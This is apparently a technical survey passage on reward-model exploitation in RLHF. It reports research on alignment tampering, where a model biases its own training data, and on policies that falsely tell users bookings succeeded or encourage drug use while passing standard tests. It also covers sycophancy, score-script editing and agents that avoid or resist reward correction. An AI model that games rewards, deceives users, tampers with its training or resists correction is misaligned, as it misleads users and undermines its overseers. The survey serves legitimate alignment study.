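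To isolate the effect of the data, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the tampered pairs and used them to train two clean models, which had no built-in link between bias and quality. Between the start of training and the version whose answers GPT-4.1 rated best, the share of biased answers from Qwen3-4B roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 21.4%, while Llama-3.2-3B's share went up by four percentage points to 15.0%. As a control, they used one of the independent reward models to pick the best of several samples from the same clean models. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 lowered the share of biased answers by two or three percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the control used sampling and the main runs used PPO, but it supports the view that the tampered data caused the rise. The rise was far smaller than the rise to 100% in the model with the built-in link.

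Even a weak correlation between bias and quality can be enough for best-of-16 sampling to amplify the bias. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, sampling tripled their share, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were about as good as the others, their share did not rise.

The data also doesn't need to contain many biased pairs for the bias to be amplified. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the amplification was about as large as with the fully tampered dataset. A small part of the data can therefore have a large effect if all of it is biased in the same direction. This is a reason to be cautious about the Lipschitz condition from the section on bounds, which seemed plausible when a policy affects only a small part of a large pool of honestly labelled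 data.

### Retraining, detection and natural occurrence

Hahm and colleagues tried five rounds of retraining the reward model on fresh outputs, which might be expected to correct it (the next section covers retraining in general). After each round, they collected answers to 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, added the newly labelled pairs to the old data, and trained a new reward model. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model.

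Over the five rounds, the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. The policy still became biased about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It became biased more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed the bias, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

The best policy mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had the word in both answers. Comparing two such answers gives no information about the bias. Retraining therefore diluted the old evidence in favour of "AI" without adding evidence against it. Pairs in which only the rejected answer contained the word could have taught the reward model to penalise it, but they never made up more than 0.12% of all pairs.

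Reward models designed to resist spurious features had the same trade-off. Under PPO, InfoRM kept the share of biased answers to at most 59%, but its policy beat the initial model in only 64% of comparisons. For RRM, the figures were 67% and 70%. WARM's policy beat the initial model in more than 90% of comparisons, but all of its answers contained "AI".

Hahm and colleagues also propose a way to detect tampering. If a model writes two distinct kinds of answer to a prompt, numerical representations of its answers should form two clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and tested for two clusters. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering model and only 2 for an ordinary one.

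The test is much worse at finding the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Only 44% of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger phrase, and it missed 44% of the prompts that contained it. The trigger, "can you", was the most common two-word phrase among the flagged prompts, but it appeared 28 times and "of the" appeared 27 times, so someone who didn't know the trigger would have trouble picking it out.

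Alignment tampering has not been shown to happen without someone building it in, and Hahm and colleagues call this an open question. Their main experiment also used an extreme contrast, since the instructions for the unbiased training answers asked for orders to do harmful things. Their result with slightly better answers makes the effect more plausible for real models, as does earlier work they cite, in which reward models trained on truthfulness data acquired a political bias.

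None of the experiments involves a model that intends to influence its training. A model that understood RLHF could in principle deliberately protect a trait by doing its best work only in answers that show that trait. The resulting data could look exactly like the data in these experiments.

### Ratings that go missing

Paid raters label whatever developers give them, but users of a product rarely rate anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. When ratings are this rare, a policy can greatly change its apparent quality by changing which users leave ratings.

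For example, suppose two versions of the coding assistant from earlier sections each satisfy 70% of their users. The plain version gets ratings from 20% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users. The other version asks for a rating when its work went well. When the work went badly, it starts another long round of checks, and many users leave before the rating box appears. It gets ratings from 40% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users.

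| Per 1,000 sessions | Plain version | Version that manages its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 700 |
| Thumbs up | 140 | 280 |
| Thumbs down | 60 | 15 |
| Positive share of ratings | 70% | 95% |

Every rating is honest and nobody has changed their mind. Let $p$ be the share of satisfied users, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave a rating. The odds of a positive rating are then

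$$\frac{P(\text{up}\mid\text{rated})}{P(\text{down}\mid\text{rated})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t_1}{t_0}$$

The second factor is 1 for the plain version and 8 for the other. A reward model that predicts the log-odds of a thumbs-up would therefore score the other version higher by $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. That version could satisfy as few as 23% of its users and still score as high as the plain one. Collecting more ratings would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

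Developers can instead count silence as a negative rating, as Han and colleagues did when they labelled every message without a Love reaction as 0. The score is then the share of all sessions with a thumbs-up, $p\,t_1$, which is 14% for the plain version and 28% for the second. A policy can still raise this score by asking happy users for a rating, but no longer by getting rid of unhappy users before they rate. The second version now has to satisfy 35% of users to match the plain one.

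Meta trained its reward model to count a response without a heart as negative, which caused a related problem. Users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only a little.

Han and colleagues also noticed that users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly. When they optimized too hard for Love reactions, the policy learned to write repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Most likely, a goodbye prompts the reaction without making the answer better, which raises $t_1$ and leaves $p$ unchanged. This was gaming, because the reward model had already finished training, but the goodbyes and the hearts they received could end up in the next reward model's training data.

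In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline but scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

Some statistical methods try to correct for missing ratings. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the observed feedback as $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the response and $T$ is 1 if the user is someone who would act on it, for example by copying the text. They estimate both factors and prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right.

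That condition is hard to check because the data determine only the product of the two probabilities. A 70% chance of liking a response and a 20% chance of acting on it give a positive signal in 14% of cases, and so do chances of 35% and 40%. Separating the two requires further information or an assumption, such as one about how each depends on the text. Wang and colleagues tested their method on public datasets in which they simulated the missing feedback, so no policy could affect $T$. If a policy learns when to ask for ratings, an estimate of $T$ from last month's conversations may already be wrong. A simpler remedy is to choose sessions at random, by a process the policy cannot influence, and pay someone to grade all of them.

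### Telling users what earns a good rating

A policy can also influence the opinions behind the ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments on this, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest policy and trained it on the ratings, using a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation.

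In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to bring a bad rating. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The false claim is input tampering, because the user's rating is based on a false account of what happened. Talking the user out of the trip is more like the missing ratings above, because it avoids the situation in which the user would complain.

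In another task, users told the chatbot about urges such as using drugs, and it learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings when it did. When only 2% of the users would reward encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were then no different from the original model's.

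Two countermeasures did poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims, but the policy talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

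All the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would rate as the simulated users did, which seems a modest assumption. They also cite another group's study from about the same time, in which RLHF led models to mislead real annotators on factual and coding questions.

The experiments provide less evidence about lasting changes in what people want. Each conversation started with a new simulated user, and the rules for rating stayed the same throughout. The drug-use task rewarded the policy for satisfying wishes that users already had. A third task came closer to testing such changes, because the policy could persuade hesitant users to do something harmful, such as take up smoking. Users who were persuaded then had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call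 this set-up unrealistic.

### Hidden incentives to change the users

A policy that shifts its users' tastes usually benefits only later, in other conversations. As the previous section explained, REINFORCE credits a conversation only with its own score, so it shouldn't reinforce such a shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this protection can fail when developers add a step that selects among learners.

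Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by improving its model or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner does not respond to it.

They tested this with a small game where an agent cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages $-0.5$. But the designers want the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation stands for any action that slightly lowers reward now and makes the environment more rewarding later.

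Agents trained with REINFORCE on immediate reward alone almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still optimized only immediate reward, but the selection step favored habitual cooperators because they were usually collecting the benefit of their previous step when the learners were compared.

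Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed even without a selection step. It cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too was set to optimize only immediate reward. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it attributed the rewards from its previous cooperation to its current cooperation.

In a simulated news service, showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and the more they liked what they saw, the more often they came back. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Some shift was inevitable in this simulation, so the finding is only that the selection in population-based training can increase it.

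Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small game but not in the news service.

AI companies also select among models when they test several versions on live users and release the one with the best ratings. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case. This selection could favour a version that changes its users' opinions only if the test lasted long enough for the changed opinions to affect the ratings.

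### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

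OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and its other evaluations generally looked good. In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Because OpenAI's live tests use thumbs ratings as one measure, any tendency of users to reward agreement could influence both the training and the test that should have caught the problem.

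OpenAI's account does not show that GPT-4o had changed what its users wanted. An existing preference for agreement would explain the ratings, and an ordinary fixed proxy that overvalues agreement would explain the rest. Shapira and colleagues analyse this mechanism. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the learned reward can too, and the covariance rule above gives the condition under which training will amplify the tendency. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model.

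In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at the time and regret later. It could also strengthen the incentives that Krueger and colleagues describe, because a reward that arrives weeks later credits a policy for whatever it has done to the user in the meantime. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with conversations of one or two steps, but they attributed this to unstable training.

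Evidence from real conversations is hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, examines those that could disempower the user. In high-risk domains, these were more common in months when the domain was more popular. According to the study, this correlation cannot show whether users prefer such conversations.

A randomised test could measure changes in the raters more directly. Developers would assign users to different versions of a model for several months and then ask all of them to rate the same set of responses. A systematic difference between the groups' ratings would mean that the models had changed their users' standards.

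## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

When a policy has learned to exploit its reward model, developers can collect comparisons of its latest outputs and train a new reward model on them. Iterated RLHF repeats this process in rounds. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF in production is rarely a single pass. Retraining can correct the reward model's errors, but it also makes each new reward model depend on earlier policies.

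### One round, step by step

Wolf and colleagues write the procedure as a loop. Round $k$ begins with $\pi_{k-1}$, the policy from the previous round, or with the reference policy if $k = 1$.

1. The policy $\pi_{k-1}$ writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters choose the response they prefer.
3. The developers add these comparisons to the ones from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones.
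4. They train a new reward model $\hat r_k$ on the resulting data, starting from the same pretrained network every time.
5. They pick a starting policy and train it against $\hat r_k$ with a KL penalty, which gives $\pi_k$.

The reward model stays frozen during step 5, so the fixed-proxy assumption holds within a round. The KL and chi-squared bounds apply there, with the starting policy as the reference and the error of $\hat r_k$ in place of the original error. Between rounds, the proxy changes in a way that depends on the outputs of $\pi_{k-1}$ and how raters reacted to them.

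If each round starts from the previous round's policy, designers can add up the bounds for the separate rounds. The total gain in true reward is then at least the sum of the proxy gains, each measured with that round's reward model, minus the sum of the bounds. But designers would have to measure the error again in every round, using graders whom the policy has not influenced.

### Why fresh comparisons can help

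Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that once a policy has moved away from the responses its reward model learned from, more comparisons of those responses may not help. A reward model too simple to represent the raters' preferences exactly will make errors, and training concentrates them where the data are thin. Even unlimited data from the first policy will therefore not make the model as accurate as possible on a later policy's responses. Training the reward model on comparisons of the later policy's responses shifts its accuracy toward those responses, where it is now needed.

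Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, and the reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The reference policy writes 100 to 200 words, so the first reward model favours length, and the policy trained on it writes 600. The second reward model, trained on comparisons of 600-word answers, favours brevity. This corrects the error. But if the developers discarded the old comparisons, the next policy may write 50 words, and the third reward model will favour length again.

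### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the simulated rater compared answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Every configuration had eight random seeds except one, which had four.

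In the first round, the gold score (the simulated rater's own score) collapsed and fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base model kept a positive gold score even at high divergences, however the developers combined the comparisons. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

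Pooling gives the reward model both more data and more varied data, and the other configurations help to separate the two effects. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons (the configuration with four seeds) had no more data than the first reward model but did much better, so it matters which policy's answers the rater compares. Training on a constant-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest comparisons alone, so most of the further gain from pooling probably came from the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization in a single round.

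When the data is pooled, each reward model takes more compute to train than the last, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models instead. Averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

After three rounds the improvement levelled off, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration. Average scores showed only part of this overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which moved apart again at high divergence in every round. Like the first reward model, each new one was therefore accurate around the responses it had learned from and less accurate further away.

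### Restarting or continuing

Developers also have to choose where each round's policy starts. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable choice. It removes whatever the policy had learned from a faulty reward model, but it also discards the rest of the earlier training, which limits how far the policy can improve.

When training continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. Less varied answers probably also make comparisons less informative, as in Hahm and colleagues' retraining experiment.

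A compromise is to start each round from the average of the previous round's initial and final policy parameters. Results improved steadily from round to round with this method, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

Continuing from the previous round's policy also weakens the KL penalty, because the penalty measures divergence only from the start of the current round. If the policies were normal distributions of equal width, four steps of 2 nats in the same direction would end 32 nats from the original policy, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means.

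### Raters that the policy cannot change

The simulated rater was a frozen network, so no policy could tire it, mislead it or change its standards, and it labelled every pair it received. Only the two factors for the policy's responses changed between rounds in the previous section's formula for how a comparison enters the data. The experiment therefore covers changes in the data distribution but not corrupted labels. It shows how much retraining helps in the favourable case where an unchanging rater is available.

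Theoretical work on online RLHF, in which the current policy supplies the data, often makes the same assumption that the policy affects which responses are compared but not how they are judged. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the current policy writes two responses to a new prompt, a "preference oracle" picks one, and the developers add the pair to a growing dataset before refitting the reward model and the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an oracle that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and evaluates a policy against the best one under a fixed true reward. If the policy can't influence the oracle's choices, policy-dependent data are useful because the policy can try responses whose reward is still uncertain.

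Gauthier and colleagues also assume a fixed true reward, but they are less optimistic. They argue that a policy can exploit the reward model's blind spots and that retraining on the resulting outputs can reinforce the errors, especially if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. (A later section covers their account of how a policy steers the next reward model.)

### When repeated retraining settles down

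Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. As more data arrive, the bank retrains its model on borrowers whom the previous model has already affected.

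Let $\phi$ be a model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\phi)$ the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. Repeated retraining computes

$$\phi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal D(\phi_k)}\big[\mathcal L(z;\phi)\big]$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a data point $z$. A model $\phi_S$ is performatively stable if retraining on $\mathcal D(\phi_S)$ returns $\phi_S$ itself. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits this description. There $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\mathcal D(\phi)$ for the data that come from a policy trained against it.

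Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity $\kappa$ limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance 1 apart, their data distributions are at most $\kappa$ apart. Perdomo and colleagues measure this by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
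- The smoothness $b$ limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data or the parameters.
- The strong convexity $c$ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.

Take two reward models a distance 1 apart. Their data differ by at most $\kappa$, so the slopes of the two retraining losses differ by at most $\kappa b$. A loss with curvature of at least $c$ turns that into a difference of at most $\kappa b/c$ between the two retrained models. If

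$$m = \frac{\kappa b}{c} < 1$$

each round brings the models closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. The remaining distance shrinks at least by the factor $m$ per round. With $m = 0.75$, up to a third of the original distance can still remain after four rounds, so the guarantee of convergence may not mean much for a developer who runs only four.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold. In the example with answer lengths, retraining on the latest data alternates between two reward models, and neither is stable.

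RLHF does not generally meet the conditions. The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex, and Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds. If every score changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of a response under the best policy for a KL penalty $\beta$ can change by a factor of up to $e^{2\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a change of about 2%. For the same $\delta$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, the value in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the factor is nearly 500 million, although a real training run stops well short of the best policy.

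Choosing the highest-scoring response, as in best-of-$n$ sampling, is worse still, because the choice switches abruptly when two scores cross. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says that most earlier work on convergence assumed limited sensitivity, but that sudden jumps are common in practice when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. It proves that repeated retraining converges if both change smoothly with the policy and the objective includes a strong enough penalty. The penalty is on squared occupancy measures, so it favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions, but its strength plays a role like that of $\beta$.

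The theorem can require a very strong penalty. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of just 0.01, the penalty coefficient must exceed about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they have almost no effect on the policy under a penalty that strong. The theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so weaker penalties may also work.

### A bias that shrinks or grows

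In the simplest version of the loop, suppose a reward model overvalues flattery by 0.1 points. The policy flatters more, its users get used to it, and the next reward model, trained on their ratings, learns a bias $m$ times as large. The table gives the bias after each of five rounds for $m = 0.75$ and $m = 1.2$. In the pooled columns, each new reward model learns the average of the biases in the ratings from all rounds so far.

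| Round | $m = 0.75$, latest data | $m = 1.2$, latest data | $m = 0.75$, pooled | $m = 1.2$, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 0.066 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.207 | 0.056 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.249 | 0.054 | 0.154 |

When the reward model is retrained on only the latest data, the bias falls by three quarters in one case and grows to two and a half times its initial size in the other. After the first round, the two biases differ by only 0.045, which a noisy evaluation could easily miss. A bound based on the first reward model's error would account for the initial bias of 0.1, but not for the 0.149 that the loop adds when $m = 1.2$.

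Pooling slows the growth of the bias without stopping it, and it slows the recovery too. Wolf and colleagues' experiments did not show this drawback because their rater never picked up a bias from the policy. Pooling is much more useful when retraining overcorrects. If $m = -1.2$, each new reward model's bias is 20% larger than the last and in the opposite direction, so retraining on the latest data alone produces growing swings. With pooling, the positive and negative biases largely cancel, and the bias is below 0.001 by the fifth round. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove a related general result in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, that retraining methods which also use data from earlier rounds converge for a broader class of problems.

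### Why a stable point need not be a good one

In the table, the bias goes to zero when $m$ is small, but only because the loop has no other source of bias. Suppose raters also slightly prefer flattery, which adds 0.02 to the bias in every round. With $m = 0.75$ and the latest data, the bias then converges to $0.02/(1 - 0.75) = 0.08$, four times what the raters' preference would have produced without the loop.

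Developers who looked only at new ratings would find nothing wrong. A 2023 review, also called *Performative Prediction*, gives a simple test for stability, which is to collect data under the current model, refit, and see whether the refitted model does better. The review compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they bring about never contradict them. A reward model can pass this test if its raters have adapted to its errors. To detect the bias of 0.08, developers would need ratings from people who had not used the product.

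A stable point can even be the worst one available. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem with a single parameter $\phi$, in which using the model produces the data point $z = \kappa\phi$ and the loss is $-b\,\phi z + \tfrac{c}{2}\phi^2$. Retraining multiplies $\phi$ by $\kappa b/c$, as in the table, so with $\kappa b/c = 0.75$ it converges to $\phi = 0$. A model's loss on its own data is $(\tfrac{c}{2} - \kappa b)\,\phi^2$, which at this ratio equals $-\tfrac{c}{4}\phi^2$ and is highest at $\phi = 0$.

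Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions. When a policy takes the first action with probability $p$, the reward is $0.5 - 0.2p$ for the first action and $0.5 + 0.2p$ for the second. Always taking the second action is stable and gives a reward of 0.5. Taking the first action a quarter of the time raises the average reward to 0.525, because it increases the reward for the second. Retraining doesn't lead to this better policy, because it treats the current rewards as fixed, and the first action's current reward is never higher than the second's.

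In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) note that earlier methods of this kind aim only for stable policies. They propose an algorithm that finds the optimal policy, the one that receives the most reward once the environment has responded to it. If that reward is a proxy, the total includes whatever the policy gains by changing the proxy, so moving from a stable policy to the optimal one could make the true outcome worse. Miller and colleagues' measure has the same problem when the model is a reward model, because the model can lower its error in predicting the raters by making them more predictable, like the news recommender in the previous section.

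### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without collecting any new labels. They keep the comparisons of the first policy's responses and give each one a weight, which is the probability that the current policy $\pi_i$ would write the pair divided by the probability under the first policy $\pi_1$:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)\,\pi_i(y'\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_1(y'\mid x)}$$

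If $\pi_i$ is five times as likely as $\pi_1$ to write each response, the pair of responses counts 25 times in the loss. This technique, called importance weighting, makes the average weighted loss on the old data equal to the average loss on data from $\pi_i$. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, the reweighted reward model becomes as accurate on the current policy's responses as a model of its kind can be. But their bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

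For language models, the largest weight can be very large. If the current policy gives each of 50 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) a probability 1.2 times as high, a response becomes about 9,100 times as likely and a pair of such responses about 83 million times. A few comparisons would then dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 83 million into 1.02, and also limit large weights separately. The resulting weights are nearly equal for many pairs, and the proof no longer applies to them.

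The method still did well in tests. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model rated the policy's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after two reweighted retrainings, averaged over three seeds. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the first one. In a separate comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary PPO, 67.5% with only the new penalty, and 71.7% with the full method. About two thirds of the improvement came with the change to the penalty, and the rest is uncertain because this comparison used only one seed.

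The formula for $w$ also has no term for the raters' judgments. Ackermann and colleagues assume that people would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it, so the probability of the label cancels. If the current policy has changed its users' opinions, the weighted data will not match what those users would now say. This helps with the problem of influence, because the reward model keeps learning from opinions that people held before the policy could affect them. The policy can still change how much weight each old comparison gets, and any bias in the original labels remains. Reweighting also cannot supply comparisons that nobody made. If none of the first policy's answers reached 600 words, for example, no choice of weights will teach the reward model how people judge answers that long.

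## Optimising the current reward function

Current-reward-function optimization aims to remove the policy's reason for changing its reward function. The agent judges all future outcomes by its present reward function, even if that function later changes. Collecting new comparisons and reweighting old ones, by contrast, correct a reward model after a policy has exploited it.

### A change of one subscript

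The idea goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program makes a rewrite only after proving that it yields more utility than leaving the code unchanged. It could in principle replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, but it must first prove that the new function is "useful according to the present utility function" (Schmidhuber, quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions*). A function that gives everything the maximum score would normally fail this test, because a program that adopted it would stop working towards the old goal.

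Everitt and colleagues apply the same principle to reinforcement learning. In the notation of their formal model, $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the parameters of the reward function in force at that step, and $m$ is the last step. At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of the sum on the left, and a current-reward-function agent that of the sum on the right:

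$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

Only the subscript of $\Theta^R$ changes. The agent can't influence $\Theta^R_k$ at step $k$, because its value precedes the agent's choice.

Suppose the coding assistant from earlier sections expects to write a program that passes 60% of its tests, and could also edit the scoring script to return full marks. An ordinary agent compares 1.0 with 0.6 and edits the script. A current-reward-function agent uses the current script to score the program it expects to write in each case. It gets 0.6 either way, minus whatever it loses by spending time on the edit.

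An ordinary agent only has to predict its rewards, whereas an agent with this design has to predict states and apply its reward function to them. Everitt and colleagues note in their comparison of safety frameworks that this is easiest if the agent knows the function's parameters.

### Predicting one's own later actions

At step $k+1$ the agent switches to $\Theta^R_{k+1}$, so it may undo its own work. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks, the agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after a user corrects the function. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and an agent can deal with it in two ways.

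A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is then in force. To choose an action, it works backwards from the last step and calculates what it would do at each later step under every possible reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's reward function would guide all its later actions, even though it won't. Its calculation is simpler because it doesn't have to predict future reward functions.

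The difference determines whether the agent accepts correction. On the board that Everitt and colleagues use, the user's tile lies on the agent's direct route to the rocks and diamonds, and walking around it takes two extra steps. Suppose the agent delivers one object. If it takes the direct route, it crosses the user's tile, the user corrects its reward function, and it delivers a diamond, which stays in the goal area for 10 steps. If it walks around the tile, it delivers a rock, which stays there for 8 steps.

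| | Past the user | Around the user |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | −8 |
| TI-considering agent's estimate | −10 | 8 |
| TI-ignoring agent's estimate | 10 | 8 |

The TI-considering agent correctly predicts that it would deliver a diamond after the correction, but it scores the diamond with the current reward function, which gives −1 per step. It therefore walks around the user, stays off the tiles that change the reward function, and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver a rock by either route and takes the shorter one. The user then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe the same behaviour for optimal agents of each kind.

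The TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to correction. It meets the user only because the user is in its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on delivering rocks. It would just as readily step on a tile that changes the reward function if that tile lay on its shortest route.

### Protecting the function or allowing corrections

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) preferred the TI-considering design in an earlier analysis, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which compares three agents that can rewrite their own utility functions at any time. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that scores the future with its future utility function has an incentive to make this change, because with a discount factor of 0.9 the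 constant function is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest value possible, however badly the agent then plays.

An agent that uses its current utility function and predicts how a change would affect its later play refuses to adopt the constant function, because it would then rate every move equally and win fewer games. The paper proves that such an agent still acts optimally by its original utility function after any modifications it makes. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a modified policy may still act badly in others. Hibbard had earlier proved a similar result for an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain, whereas the 2016 theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

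The third agent uses its current utility function but ignores how modifying itself would change its later behaviour, as a TI-ignoring agent does. It assigns the same value to modifying itself as to leaving itself alone, so it may damage its own circuitry by accident.

These results favour the TI-considering design partly because the paper measures performance by the initial utility function and assumes that this function is right. If the function is wrong, the agent resists correction. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may turn itself into one that no longer learns, and that an agent that has to explore may stop, because exploration usually lowers utility in the short run.

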